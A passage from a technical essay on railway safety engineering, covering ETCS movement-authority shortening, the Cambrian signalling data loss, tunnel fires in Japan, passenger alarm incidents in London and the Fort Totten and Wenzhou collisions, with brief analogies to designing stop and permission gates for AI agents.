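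A related French system avoided the problem by accident. On the high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg, track maintenance staff in a different building managed the restrictions. To avoid calling on them after every restart, engineers changed that line's RBC to keep restrictions in non-volatile memory, which survives a restart. Ansaldo could have made the same change on the Cambrian lines but considered it unnecessary, because the signallers were checking the screen.

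Technicians restarted the RBC and the GEST server several times on 20 October, but this did not fix the fault either. If the database was corrupt, the equipment read the same bad data after each restart. Service returned to normal at 15:50, after staff had cleared the database, re-entered the restrictions and sent a test train over the line at reduced speed to confirm that the restrictions appeared in the cab.

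### Recovering the state or assuming the worst

RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Network Rail to introduce a mandatory safety procedure for buying and modifying critical software, to improve how the industry learns from software failures, and to make sure that data investigators might need is preserved while service is being restored. It asked Hitachi STS, which had absorbed Ansaldo, to review its safety processes, including how software warns users of internal failures and handles corrupt data. It also asked Hitachi for a technical solution that would guarantee, to SIL 4, that restrictions are correct after a restart. Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, said in a statement on RAIB's website, "Digital railways need to detect when they have failed".

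Until the technical solution was ready, the control centre relied on procedures. At first, staff re-entered every restriction by hand after a restart and ran a test train. Later, they triggered a second restart and checked the upload with a separate data logger, which gave them independent evidence that the GEST screen had not provided.

The RBC now keeps temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter from ORR to RAIB (Stewart, 2024). Network Rail has used this arrangement since May 2022, and tests showed that it had eliminated the 2017 failure.

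The letter also includes an account from HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, of why it did not expect the same failure. HS1's interlockings hold the temporary restrictions, and the control system gets its information from them when it restarts, so the signaller's screen should match what trains receive. Staff can also set restrictions with padlocked switches in equipment rooms along the line, and a power cut does not affect these switches. An interlocking that restarts automatically applies all the remote protections in its area, so it does not need a record of which ones were in force.

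The Cambrian RBC could have done something similar by imposing a low speed limit on the whole line after a restart until it had received and confirmed the list of restrictions. Trains would have been late after every restart, perhaps a dozen times a year. But the missing upload would have been obvious, because the low limit would have stayed in place until someone dealt with it.

A gate on an AI agent could lose information in the same way. Suppose the gate keeps a list of ports that the agent has opened and still needs to close. If the gate crashes and restarts with an empty list, it may refuse the call that closes a port because it has no record that the agent opened the port. The gate needs either a list that survives a crash or a rule that treats every port the agent could have opened as open until it has been checked.

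## Shortening a train's permission by radio

Approach locking needs a timer because the interlocking gets no reply from the approaching train. The European Train Control System (ETCS) can use a two-way radio link, so onboard equipment can calculate whether the train can still stop at a new place and send back the answer.

ETCS is the train control part of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which the Cambrian lines use. By late 2024, railways had fitted some form of it to about 17% of the European Union's core network, according to *Unlocking the future of ERTMS in Europe* by UNIFE, the rail suppliers' association. On a line with radio signalling, the interlocking still sets and locks routes, and the radio block centre (RBC) sends each train its movement authority, along with the gradients and speed limits on the way. This permission runs out at a point called the end of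 authority.

The equipment on the train uses this information to calculate a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop in time. The European Transport Workers' Federation's *ERTMS Appendix 2 Glossary* (2019) describes the equipment as supervising the train's speed against its position. A heavy freight train and a short passenger train with the same authority start braking at different places because their brakes differ. As a train nears its curve, the cab display first indicates that the driver will soon have to brake. If the driver brakes too late, the equipment applies the brakes itself.

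The equipment measures the train's position from the last balise, a beacon fixed between the rails. Small errors build up as the train moves on, so the equipment works with a range of possible positions for the front of the train. The rearmost of these is the minimum safe front end, the point that the front of the train has certainly reached.

### Three ways to take permission back

The rules are in the ETCS system requirements specification, SUBSET-026. ERA's *ETCS Art10SP CRs* (2022), a set of agreed corrections to version 3.6.0, gives the exact tests for the co-operative request and the conditional emergency stop, two of the three methods.

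In a co-operative request, the RBC proposes a new end of authority closer to the train than the current one. The on-board equipment works out where the driver would get the first indication to brake for the new end. If the front of the train has not reached that point, the equipment accepts the request, and the shorter authority replaces the old one. If the train is past that point, the equipment rejects it, and the old authority stays valid. The equipment reports the result to the RBC.

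A conditional emergency stop also specifies a place, but the equipment checks whether the train has passed it. If the minimum safe front end is beyond the place, the equipment rejects the order and the train continues under its old authority. Otherwise the equipment accepts the order, even if the train is too close to stop there. A train that may or may not have passed the place is treated as not having passed it, so uncertainty about position leads to braking.

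The effect of accepting a shorter authority depends on where the new end lies. There is often some spare track between the end of authority and the first real danger, such as a set of points. The equipment also stores this second limit, called the supervised location. Close to the end of authority, a train may be allowed to move forward at a low "release speed", commonly no more than 40 km/h. Some authorities instead end at a place the train may pass at speed, because the RBC is expected to extend them.

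| Stated stopping place | What the on-board equipment does | Reply to the RBC |
|---|---|---|
| Already passed | Keeps the old authority | Rejected |
| At or before the current end | Makes it the new end, with no release speed | Accepted, end updated |
| Beyond the current end, but not beyond the supervised location | Keeps the end, moves the supervised location to the stated place and removes the release speed | Accepted, end not updated |
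| Beyond the supervised location | Changes nothing | Accepted, end not updated |
| Beyond an end that the train could pass at speed | Turns that end into a place to stop, with no release speed | Accepted, end updated |

An unconditional emergency stop names no stopping location and applies wherever the train is. The train's equipment applies the emergency brakes at once. It then sends an acknowledgement in which the field for the result of a conditional stop is set to "not relevant". According to the ERTMS Users Group's engineering guideline *Overall ETCS* (2024), the train then cannot move until the RBC revokes the order.

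Messages from the RBC identify a train's position by referring to a balise that the train has reported. If the RBC does not recognise that balise and sends "unknown" instead, the equipment may reject even an unconditional stop, so the Users Group advises against sending one with an "unknown" reference.

Once the equipment accepts either kind of emergency stop, it rejects any new movement authority until the RBC revokes the stop. This prevents a routine extension, sent a second later by another part of the system, from accidentally cancelling the stop.

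### One train, three orders

The train from the earlier example is running at 100 km/h and brakes at 0.7 m/s², so it needs about 550 m to stop. Its authority runs through a junction, and the signaller now wants it to stop at a marker board before the points. We assume that the display gives its indication ten seconds before the driver has to brake, which is about 280 m at this speed, and that the emergency brakes slow the train at 1.0 m/s², stopping it in about 390 m. Real ETCS curves include further margins.

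If the RBC sends a co-operative request when the train is 1,200 m from the board, the equipment accepts it because the train is still 370 m short of the indication point, which is 830 m from the board. About 13 seconds later the driver sees the indication, and the train stops normally.

At 700 m the equipment rejects the same request, although a driver who began braking within five seconds could still stop at the board. The test allows for the normal sequence of warnings, so a rejection does not prove that the train cannot stop. The RBC can then send a conditional stop for the same board, which the equipment accepts because the train has not passed it. A driver who reacts promptly can still stop there.

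At 300 m the equipment also accepts a conditional stop and sends the same reply, but this time even the emergency brakes cannot stop the train before the board. The train passes the board at about 47 km/h and stops about 86 m beyond it, possibly on the points.

Once the equipment has confirmed that the front of the train is 50 m past the board, it rejects the conditional stop. An unconditional stop would still stop the train, but about 440 m beyond the board, regardless of what is there. The same order sent when the train was 700 m before the board would have stopped it about 310 m short of the board.

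### What the interlocking can release

The Users Group allows the trackside to release the route without a timer after the equipment accepts a co-operative request. The other rows of this table follow from what each reply proves:

| Order | Reply | What the interlocking can release |
|---|---|---|
| Co-operative request | Accepted | The route beyond the new end, at once |
| Co-operative request | Rejected | Nothing, because the old authority is still valid |
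| Conditional stop | Accepted | Nothing until the train has stopped or a timer has run out, because it may overrun the stated place |
| Conditional stop | Rejected | Nothing ahead of the train, because the old authority is still valid |
| Unconditional stop | Acknowledged | Nothing until the train has stopped or a timer has run out |

With an accepted co-operative request, the signaller can set the route for another train while the first one is still braking.

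The patent application *Method for releasing a route after cancellation of the route* (European Patent Office, 2010) describes the messages exchanged when a route is cancelled. The interlocking notifies the radio block centre (RBC) of the planned cancellation. The RBC replies whether this affects any train under its control and, if so, sends that train a command to shorten its authority. The interlocking releases the route only after the train has acknowledged the command and the RBC has then sent a second confirmation. How much protection this gives depends on the kind of command. If a train accepts a co-operative request, it has room to stop, but its acknowledgement of a plain order may mean only that the order arrived.

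Releasing the route immediately also makes safety depend more on the brakes. If the rails are slippery and the train slides past the new end of its permission, the points beyond may already have moved for another train. Approach locking would have kept them locked while the timer ran. The driver can select "slippery rail" on the cab display, but this helps only if the driver knows about the problem in time.

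ETCS trains can also report that they have stopped, which a track circuit cannot show. The Users Group recommends releasing the overlap beyond the end of authority when the trackside detects a standstill, instead of waiting for the timer. But *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026), a draft procedure from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research body, notes that suppliers use different criteria for a standstill. A train that reports one may still be moving slightly.

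A gate on an AI agent could use something like the co-operative request. Before cancelling a task, it would check whether the task can still stop before a particular step, such as a payment, and release the reserved records only if it can. On a train, the reply to the request comes from equipment that measures the speed and position and then enforces the new limit. An agent's own statement that it can stop would be much weaker evidence, so the reply should come from the payment tool, which records whether the payment has gone out and can block it from being sent later.

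### When no reply comes

The Users Group recommends an unconditional stop for a train that has rejected a conditional one or failed to answer it. If the radio has failed, the unconditional stop will not arrive either. The on-board equipment therefore has a timer that restarts with every message from the RBC. The response when the timer runs out depends on the country. ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of a handbook for drivers, lists three possibilities: emergency braking to a standstill, ordinary braking, or no reaction.

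The timer cannot be very short, because radio links sometimes drop out and recover. ERA's corrections to the specifications include an example in which the gap between the last message before an interruption and the first one after it is 22 to 38.5 seconds. A train at 100 km/h covers 610 to 1,070 m in that time. A co-operative request that the equipment would have accepted at 1,200 m would probably arrive too late after such a gap.

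Any message resets the timer, including routine ones, so if a stop order gets lost but a routine message arrives just afterwards, the train keeps running. The Users Group therefore recommends that the RBC send nothing unrelated to safety while it waits for a train to acknowledge an emergency message or a shortened authority.

### Trips

An unconditional stop trips the train. Europe's Rail's *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by the Signaller*, another draft procedure, defines a trip as ETCS irrevocably applying the emergency brakes until the train stops. The driver cannot release the brakes to reach a better stopping place, and the signaller cannot cancel the braking if the alarm is false.

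Trains also trip for reasons other than an order from the signaller. The ERA handbook's list includes passing the end of authority without permission, failing to read an expected balise and losing radio contact for too long. Before the train restarts, the signaller must decide whether it can move safely and whether it needs special instructions, revoke any stop order, and authorise the driver to go.

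ERA's glossary entry *Emergency stop order* defines the term as an order to brake a train with maximum force until it stands still. An unconditional stop fits this definition, but a conditional stop at a place two kilometres ahead may not, because the train may stop under ordinary braking, with no trip.

The Users Group advises against tripping trains merely to change their route or timetable. It also describes two other ways to stop a train. The RBC can order a shorter authority without first checking whether the train can comply, but this may trip the train if it overruns the new end. Or the signaller can impose a temporary speed restriction of 0 km/h on a stretch of track, for example because there are people or animals beside it. The train then brakes but keeps its authority, and does not trip unless it passes the end of that authority, so it is easier to restart. The restriction must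 be long enough for a train at line speed to stop within it, because a train still braking as it left the far end would be free to continue.

### The April 2026 drafts

Europe's Rail prepared both draft procedures for a workshop on 21 April 2026. According to the workshop's web page, *ERTMS Conference* (Europe's Rail, 2026), one is for stopping a single train and the other is for slowing or stopping every train in an area, for example when people are on the track. Both cover dangers that the signalling system cannot deal with by itself and that the signaller must act on, perhaps after a phone call.

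The single-train draft calls for commands that revoke authority in a way that "avoids enforced emergency braking or reduces it to an absolute minimum". It also calls for as few different commands as possible, because a signaller choosing among many in an emergency may pick the wrong one. The signaller would select a stopping place anywhere between the front of the train and the danger. Preferably, the train should not trip, and should not stop in a non-stopping area, where standing would be unsafe or impractical. The draft acknowledges that choosing a place very close to the train may still cause emergency braking or a trip.

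The area draft lets the signaller draw a boundary on the screen, or pick a list of track sections, and choose a maximum speed, which is 0 km/h by default. For each train in or approaching the area, the trackside equipment then calculates where the train can reach the new speed, and sends an updated authority with a text message telling the driver to brake. If the driver is too slow, ETCS applies the brakes but does not trip the train. A train that leaves the area goes back to its original speed limit and authority. The signaller has to separately contact the drivers of any trains that ETCS is not supervising.

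The draft argues that tripping these trains would add little safety and cause much more disruption. A trip takes control away from the driver, wears the brakes and may damage heavy freight trains, and getting the trains moving again takes time. A driver who keeps control can avoid stopping in an unsuitable place, particularly if the chosen speed is above zero. The signaller may also have to stop or slow many trains when only a few will come near the danger. Existing rules for a radio emergency call already work much like this, with drivers who receive one slowing down at once and running on sight unless the signaller tells them otherwise.

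The argument is strongest when nobody knows exactly where the danger is. When a single train is heading straight at the danger, harder braking can make a large difference. In the example above, the emergency brakes stop the train in about 390 m. With ordinary braking at 0.7 m/s², it would still be going about 55 km/h at that point. A driver who saw someone on the track could use the emergency brakes without a trip, but might see them too late. The draft gives no figures for how often this would matter.

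Avoiding emergency braking also depends on how accurately the trackside equipment estimates each train's brakes. In a co-operative request, the train's own equipment calculates whether there is room to stop. Here the trackside equipment calculates the stopping place from an assumed braking performance, which can differ by type of train. If the assumed performance is better than the train's actual performance, the emergency brakes come on immediately, and if it is worse, the train runs further than necessary towards the danger.

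### What the safety reviewers objected to

The reviewers suggested wording that would have each train inside the area stop at the nearest place it can reach without emergency braking, and approaching trains stop at the boundary if they can.

They did object to letting the signaller draw the area during an emergency. Drawing takes time, and a signaller under pressure may put the boundary in the wrong place. They asked whether areas could be prepared in advance, which would make them quicker to use and less prone to error. The draft mentions predefined areas as an option where speed matters. But a prepared area would often be larger than the danger requires, so it would stop more trains.

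They also wanted to remove the option of slowing trains instead of stopping them, because a separate procedure already covers speed restrictions and they did not want two commands for the same function. This would simplify the signaller's choice but remove one of the draft's main ways of keeping trains from stopping in bad places. The signaller would have to use the other procedure for that during an emergency.

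The reviewers also asked who makes sure that every train has actually stopped. If radio interference prevents a train from confirming its new authority, the signaller may need to notice the missing reply and act on it. The reviewers could not tell from the draft how a signaller would identify the trains that ETCS is not supervising. They also complained that the draft describes technical solutions before establishing the operational need, and gives no examples of the dangers it is meant to address.

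These comments were still marked open in the version of 16 April 2026, whose disclaimer describes it as an interim state of the discussion "without a final decision". The single-train procedure is marked as in progress. Europe's Rail had also not decided whether text messages are acceptable for safety-related instructions, or what should happen when an emergency area includes a non-stopping area. One option in the draft is to require a speed above zero there, so that trains keep moving until they are clear of it.

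## Fires in tunnels: when the train should keep moving

The Kitaguni, an overnight express from Osaka to Aomori, entered the Hokuriku Tunnel in central Japan soon after 1 am on 6 November 1972, with 761 people on board. At about 1:10 a passenger told a conductor that the dining car was on fire. The driver learned of the fire a minute later and stopped the train at 1:13, with 5.3 km of tunnel behind it and about 8.6 km ahead. The Japanese National Railways (JNR) operating manual required trains to stop immediately for a fire, whatever the length of the tunnel, as Nakao explains in *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel*. Thirty people died, all from carbon monoxide poisoning, and 714 were injured.

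Hisamune and Nakayama (2015), in *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire*, reconstruct what happened after the train stopped. The crew could not put out the fire with extinguishers, so they tried to isolate the dining car. Most of them gathered behind it and had uncoupled the rear coaches by about 1:34. Fire and smoke then kept them from uncoupling the ten coaches in front. At about 1:45 they gave up and decided to run the front of the train out of the tunnel, but the power failed at 1:52. *Suffocation deaths in rail tunnel* (The Press, 1972) reported the next day that the train had moved only about 200 yards.

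The train had stood for 39 minutes with power available. Trains normally passed through the whole tunnel in about ten minutes, so the remaining 8.6 km would have taken about six minutes. The crew could move the train after stopping only while the power lasted, so stopping was less reversible than it seemed.

At about 2:10 the driver telephoned to ask for the power back. The controllers refused, because live wires might electrocute someone or the fire might get worse. There had been no danger of electrocution while everyone was still on the train, but by then passengers from the rear coaches were walking along the track towards the tunnel mouth, and some from the front had started climbing down.

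Everyone from the rear coaches got out. The crew had earlier told passengers in the front coaches to stay in their seats, and the order to leave did not reach all of them. All the passengers who died were in the front coaches. Another express, the Tateyama, had stopped at a red signal on the other track, which still had power. When the signal cleared at 2:20, the Tateyama's driver moved forward slowly, found people on the track and took about 250 of them on board. The train then reversed out of the tunnel.

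### The driver who had kept going

A train had caught fire in the same tunnel less than three years earlier. On 6 December 1969 the crew of the Nihonkai, a sleeper express carrying about 500 people, found a fire in the generator car behind the locomotive. The train was 4 or 5 km from the end of the tunnel. The driver kept going because he judged that stopping inside would make it harder to fight the fire and get people out. Other crew members used extinguishers to slow the fire and moved passengers from the two nearest coaches towards the rear. The train stopped about 300 m outside the tunnel at around 6:25, and the fire brigade put the fire out by about 7:00. Nobody was hurt.

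JNR punished the Nihonkai's driver for breaking the rule. According to Hisamune and Nakayama, who worked from newspapers of the time and later books, JNR withdrew the punishment only after investigating the 1972 fire. They also argue that the Kitaguni's crew obeyed the rule because the Nihonkai's driver had been punished. This is plausible, but they quote no crew member saying so.

The comparison is imperfect because the Nihonkai had about half as far to go and its fire was in a vehicle that carried equipment instead of passengers. Its escape does not prove that the Kitaguni's fire would have stayed in the dining car for another six minutes. But the Kitaguni had ten coaches in front of the fire and only two behind it, so running forwards would probably have carried the smoke away from most of the passengers.

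In 1972 JNR began a series of large burning tests on standing and moving trains. JNR's *Behavior of a Fire on a Running Train* describes the first test on a moving train, held in the open air on the Karikachi test track, which examined how heat, smoke and gases affected neighbouring vehicles and the people in them. By 1977 the tests had included tunnels and both old and fireproofed vehicles. Takita (1977) surveyed them in *Research on Prevention of Train Fire* and concluded that a train on fire in a tunnel should keep moving.

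JNR changed the rule accordingly. Drivers now had to leave the tunnel before stopping if the train could still run, instead of stopping on the spot in all circumstances. JNR also withdrew that type of dining car, made new vehicles more fire-resistant, and announced smoke control, escape passages and self-powered rescue vehicles for long tunnels.

The new rule still depends on the train being able to run. An electric train needs power from the line. If a fire burns through the pipe of an automatic brake, the kind the Armagh train lacked, the train will stop inside the tunnel.

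In May 2011 an express in Hokkaido made an emergency stop in a tunnel after its engine caught fire, and burned out. The passengers survived because they left without waiting for instructions. Mass Transit's *Sapporo* reports that the Japanese railway companies all told drivers to avoid stopping in tunnels or on bridges, but gave no clear instructions for a train that had already stopped there. JR Hokkaido also required its crew to confirm a fire by sight, which other companies in the JR group did not require.

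### Marking the places where a train should not stop

A driver with a fire on board needs to know which places ahead are bad for stopping. ETCS can show non-stopping areas, such as long bridges, on the cab display. It can also show tunnel stopping areas, which are places inside a tunnel intended for emergency stops. The ERTMS Users Group recommends sending permanent markings like these with the movement authority, so that they change whenever the route does.

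The display can show only three such conditions at once, and the specifications provide no way to rank them. Several could apply near a tunnel, since they also include instructions to lower the pantograph (the arm that collects current from the overhead wire) and warnings of gaps in radio coverage. The Users Group recommends designing each line so that no more than three apply together. If a signaller adds a temporary condition where three already apply, the radio block centre should warn the signaller and prompt them to say which matter most.

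These markings cannot help once ETCS has tripped the train, because the driver no longer controls where it stops.

### Reversing away from a fire

Sometimes a train cannot go forwards, perhaps because the line ahead is blocked or the smoke is coming from there. The Tateyama's passengers escaped because their train could reverse. ETCS has a reversing mode for this kind of evacuation. It gives the train a maximum speed and distance instead of a full movement authority, and the equipment does not calculate a braking curve. The equipment also does not monitor the radio link, so a train that already has its distance can keep reversing if the radio fails.

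When a train reverses, the railway must keep a safety margin clear beyond the permitted distance. The margin must cover the length of the longest train allowed on the line, because ETCS measures the position of the cab end while the other end leads. It must also cover the longest expected braking distance and any error in measuring how far the train has gone. For example, suppose the longest train is 400 m and may need 200 m to stop, and the distance measurement could be wrong by 5%. After the train has reversed 3 km, the error could be 150 m, so the railway needs to keep 750 m clear beyond the limit.

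The railway also has to decide when to give a train permission to reverse. It can wait until the track behind is confirmed clear, or until a dispatcher sends a command, so that the train doesn't hit another one. But if a fire damages the track circuits or the radio link, the permission may never arrive. The ERTMS Users Group warns that this "could be a bigger risk in some situations" and gives a tunnel fire as its example.

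The Users Group's alternative is to send the permission before the train enters the tunnel. If the train then stops inside, the option to reverse appears on the driver's display whether or not the radio works. Operating rules have to provide the missing check by requiring the driver to ask the dispatcher for spoken permission if they can reach each other. If they can't, the driver decides alone.

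If a train has permission in advance to reverse, the equipment will not stop it from reversing towards another train that has followed it into the tunnel. Allowing only one train at a time into each tunnel would reduce this risk, but it would also reduce the number of trains the line can carry. The guideline does not prescribe one of the two designs for every line. The choice depends on how likely a collision is compared with a fire that also cuts off communication, and on how quickly people could escape on foot.

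A gate could similarly give an AI agent permission in advance. Before the agent opens a network port, the gate could approve the later call that closes it, so the agent can still close the port if the gate's connection to its human reviewer fails. The approval would have to be limited to that port, because permission to change any firewall rule would be much more dangerous.

### Alarms that leave the stopping place to the driver

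Passengers often notice a fire before the driver does, but they usually do not know whether the next kilometre is a good place to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that when Britain first required a passenger alarm by law, in 1868, it had to be a way to communicate with the crew. By 1933 the label on the alarm handle told passengers to pull it to stop the train, and warned of a £5 penalty for improper use. Misuse remains common. One British operator recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

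Modern passenger alarms work differently between stations than at a platform. The European standard EN 16334-1, whose scope appears in BSI's *Railway applications passenger alarm system*, lets the driver keep the train moving or stop it at a safe location. The train stops automatically if it is at a platform or if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm. The contents list of the Slovenian edition (SIST, 2022) has separate entries for advising the passenger, recognising the driver's action and requesting the brake.

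The driver's acknowledgement of the alarm matters because the driver may be ill or may not have noticed it. If the train carried on whenever someone pulled the handle in a tunnel, there might be nobody choosing where to stop. Under the European standard, the train stops unless the driver has shown, by acknowledging the alarm, that someone is dealing with it.

London Underground trains use a similar distinction. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) explains that the passenger alarm applies the emergency brake if any part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise the train continues automatically to the next station, where it is easier to deal with an emergency. In both cases the driver can talk to passengers in the carriage where someone has pulled the handle.

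### Passengers who thought nobody was responding

At Holland Park on 25 August 2013, an electrical fault in a motor sent smoke into a crowded train just as it was leaving. A passenger pulled the alarm and the train stopped after about five metres, with part of the first carriage in the tunnel and the rest of the train beside the platform. The doors stayed locked. The driver spoke to passengers in one carriage, who shouted that there was a fire, but the driver heard "there's a fight". The driver then reported the alarm to the line controller and set off through the train to investigate, without making an announcement to the other carriages.

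The first passenger climbed out between two carriages about 100 seconds after the train stopped. Around a dozen more, including children, followed over the next two minutes. RAIB reports that they climbed over safety barriers to reach the platform, although Perez writes that they climbed onto the track. Staff opened the first doors after about three minutes, and the driver opened the rest a minute later. Nobody reported an injury, and the fire brigade found that the train was not on fire.

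RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) describes a very similar incident on 5 May 2023. This time the train travelled about 35 metres before it stopped, leaving two of its six carriages in the tunnel. The smoke probably came from debris heating up on electrical braking equipment. Passengers heard no announcement from the driver for about four and a half minutes. Some climbed out between carriages, others broke windows, and about 100 of the 500 on board had left before staff began opening the doors. A few reported minor injuries.

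Both incidents show a weakness in the rule about platforms. Under that rule, a train counts as being at a platform even if only part of it is, but passengers can get off safely only through the doors beside the platform. At Clapham Common the driver could not open those doors without also opening some in the tunnel, where people might have stepped down beside a live rail. In both cases the alarm stopped the train as designed, so neither incident shows that carrying on to the next station would have been dangerous.

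Staff on the platform could have opened the doors from outside. The rule book allowed this in an emergency but did not define an emergency, and the assistant who got there first thought opening the doors needed a manager's permission. The assistant radioed to ask, but the manager was closing the station entrance and did not hear the full request. A control room employee eventually gave the instruction to open the doors, after the driver reported seeing people climb out.

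The driver had tried to talk to passengers in the carriage where the alarm started, but could not hear them clearly and took the smoke for a routine problem with brake dust. On this type of train, a "Driver Aware" sign lights up at the handle as soon as a passenger pulls it, and a second sign lights up when the driver answers. The first sign therefore shows only that the alarm is working, and passengers in other carriages cannot tell from either sign what is happening.

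After Holland Park, London Underground reviewed the alarm's design and proposed no changes, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*. It added a training exercise based on the incident but dropped it in 2016, before the Clapham Common driver joined the Northern line. After the Clapham Common incident, RAIB made three recommendations, covering staff procedures and training, learning from earlier incidents, and risk assessment. The first and third were still open in 2025, according to Stewart (2025) in *RAIB Report*.

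If the train carried on through a tunnel after passengers pulled the alarm, they would have even less reason to think anyone had heard them. The driver needs to tell everyone on board that the alarm was received, where the train will stop and roughly how long that will take. Passengers who don't know this may try to force the doors or climb between carriages while the train is moving.

A person who asks an AI agent to stop may have the same problem. If the agent is halfway through updating a customer's record, the gate might let it finish that record before stopping. The person should see straight away that the request has arrived and which step will be the last. Without that confirmation, they may cut the agent's network connection and leave the record half updated.

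## Stopped trains struck from behind: Fort Totten and Wenzhou

A train that stops between stations blocks the line for the next train. In the nineteenth century its crew had to protect it on foot. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the rear guard to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile at once, unless a signal box was nearer. On the way, the guard clipped detonators to the rail. These small explosive charges go off when a wheel runs over them. The guard laid one at a quarter of a mile, one at half a mile, and three more, ten yards apart, at three-quarters of a mile or beyond.

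A driver who heard a detonator had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no other signal followed, the driver had to treat the lack of one as a danger signal. Drivers, guards and gatekeepers carried detonators on duty, so any of them who found the line blocked could warn trains without asking permission.

Walking at a brisk 1.5 metres per second, a guard would need about four and a half minutes to reach the first position and more than 13 to reach the last. The 1933 rule book kept the same distances, but as trains became faster, the necessary walk became too long to be practical. Crews now telephone or radio the signaller, who holds back the trains behind. Where there are track circuits, crews can also clip a wire across the two rails, which makes the section show as occupied and puts the signals protecting it to danger.

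The clip works only if the track circuit works. In both collisions below, the same damage or fault that stopped a train also kept the equipment from detecting it.

### Fort Totten, June 2009

Washington's Metrorail had an automatic control system dating from the early 1970s. Trackside equipment detected trains with track circuits and sent each train a speed command through the rails, setting its maximum speed. If a train received no command for any reason, its permitted speed dropped to zero and it stopped.

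On the afternoon of 22 June 2009, two six-car trains were heading towards Fort Totten station, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). The first, train 214, had been slowing repeatedly because train 110 was just ahead. While train 110 stood at the platform, train 214 lost its speed commands and stopped. Its operator assumed that the commands would return once train 110 left.

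Train 112 was running behind it under automatic control. A passenger remembered the train stopping briefly while the operator announced that there was a train ahead and that they would be moving shortly. Train 112's recorded speed command fell from 55 mph to zero at 4:56:41 pm and 39 seconds later returned to 55 mph. The train accelerated, and 48 seconds later the collision cut the power to the line.

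Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed in. Nine people on train 112 died, including its operator, and ambulances took 52 people to hospital.

### One fault with two effects

Train 214 had stopped in a 738-foot (225 m) section of track. The track circuit used an audio-frequency signal, which the train's wheels should have kept from reaching the receiver. But an amplifier in the circuit's transmitter was also producing stray pulses, which bypassed the rails and reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks. The receiver responded to them as it would to the normal signal, so the section showed as clear even though the train was in it.

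The equipment sent speed commands into a section only while that section showed as occupied. Train 214 therefore received none, and stopped. The equipment also calculated train 112's speed as if train 214 did not exist. The NTSB explained in a later letter that, with a working circuit, speed commands would have kept train 214 safely behind train 110 and train 112 safely behind train 214.

The six cars were each about 75 feet long, so the whole train fitted inside the failed circuit's section with nearly 300 feet to spare. Once its last wheels had left the previous section, no circuit detected any part of the train.

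The track section had been wrongly showing as clear since 17 June, when technicians replaced a part between the rails and increased the transmitter's power, according to the NTSB findings quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure*. In later tests, the circuit failed to detect trains at 55% power, the setting on the day of the accident, but detected them at 30% and 60%. Train operators did not report a problem in those five days, because the system also reduced speed commands to keep trains apart.

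Most trains were probably moving fast enough to get through the 225 m section. A train that entered at 55 mph and braked at 1 m/s² would need about 300 m to stop, so it would leave the section at about 28 mph, pick up a speed command from the next one and accelerate again. Train 214 was going too slowly to get out of the section before it stopped.

A wire across the rails might not have protected the stopped train either. After workers removed the wreckage, investigators laid a wire across the middle of the same section, and the track circuit failed to detect it.

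### What the control centre could see

A train cannot disappear between two stations, but the equipment that calculated speed commands did not check for this. It used only the track sections reported as occupied at that moment, without comparing them with those reported a few seconds earlier.

The screens in the control centre followed each train from section to section. But faulty circuits kept making the software display trains that were not there, more than 1,000 a week. To remove these "ghost" trains, the software deleted, without raising an alarm, any train whose sections had all shown clear for 30 seconds. The same rule would delete a real train if detection failed under it.

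The software did raise an alarm when a single section seemed to have missed a train, but this happened about 3,000 times a week. The operator, the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), classed these alarms as minor, and the computer deleted them after 60 seconds if nobody responded. A train disappeared from the screen after 30 seconds without a detection, whereas the Metropolitan Railway's rule required a driver who heard nothing further to assume danger.

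### What the NTSB blamed and recommended

The NTSB named two probable causes, the failure of the track circuit equipment and WMATA's failure to routinely use a test that would have found the fault. WMATA had devised the test after a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains in 2005, nearly causing two collisions. None of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about the test. Archived data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had had the problem since at least 1988.

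The board also criticised WMATA's safety culture and the bodies meant to oversee it. It blamed some of the deaths on the design of the older cars. In 2006 it had recommended that WMATA replace these cars early or strengthen them. The front car of train 112 was one of them, and the collision destroyed the survivable space along 84% of its length.

In September 2009 the board urgently recommended that WMATA look for stray signals in its other track circuits and eliminate them. By the end of the year technicians had tested 1,482 circuits and found the same kind of oscillation as at Fort Totten in 82 of them. In eight, the oscillation was strong enough to need correcting, which took only a change in the power setting. The final report also made recommendations to six other American transit systems that used equipment from the same manufacturer.

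### Wenzhou, July 2011

In China two years later, a train stood undetected for nearly eight minutes. Its driver knew something was wrong but could not reach the dispatcher.

On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning struck repeatedly around the high-speed line near Wenzhou and blew a fuse in the LKD2-T1 control equipment at Wenzhou South station. For one section of line, the equipment kept using the last data it had collected before the fuse blew, when the section was empty. The Cambrian signallers' screen also kept showing old data in 2017, but at Wenzhou the old data controlled a signal, which stayed green. A technician noticed three faulty signals nearby but missed this one, according to the summary of the official investigation in Railway Gazette.

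Train D3115 was waiting at Yongjia, the previous station. The dispatcher, who knew about some of the faults, let it continue and told the driver to run on sight below 20 km/h after meeting a red signal. The damaged signalling then caused the train's protection system to stop it on the open line, inside the section that showed as clear. The driver tried to override the system and continue slowly, but could not get the train moving.

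Most of the times below come from *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*, by Li, Tang and colleagues, which draws on the official report. The time when the second train, D301, left Yongjia comes from an early press account, Zhengzhou Evening News' *惨剧，如何突破三道防线发生的？* (2011). The two approximate times are calculated from how long D3115 stood and how soon the collision came after it restarted.

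| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:27 to 19:34 | Severe lightning damages the control equipment |
| 19:51 | D3115 reaches Yongjia |
| 20:12 | D301 reaches Yongjia |
| about 20:21 | D3115, now past Yongjia, stops on the line |
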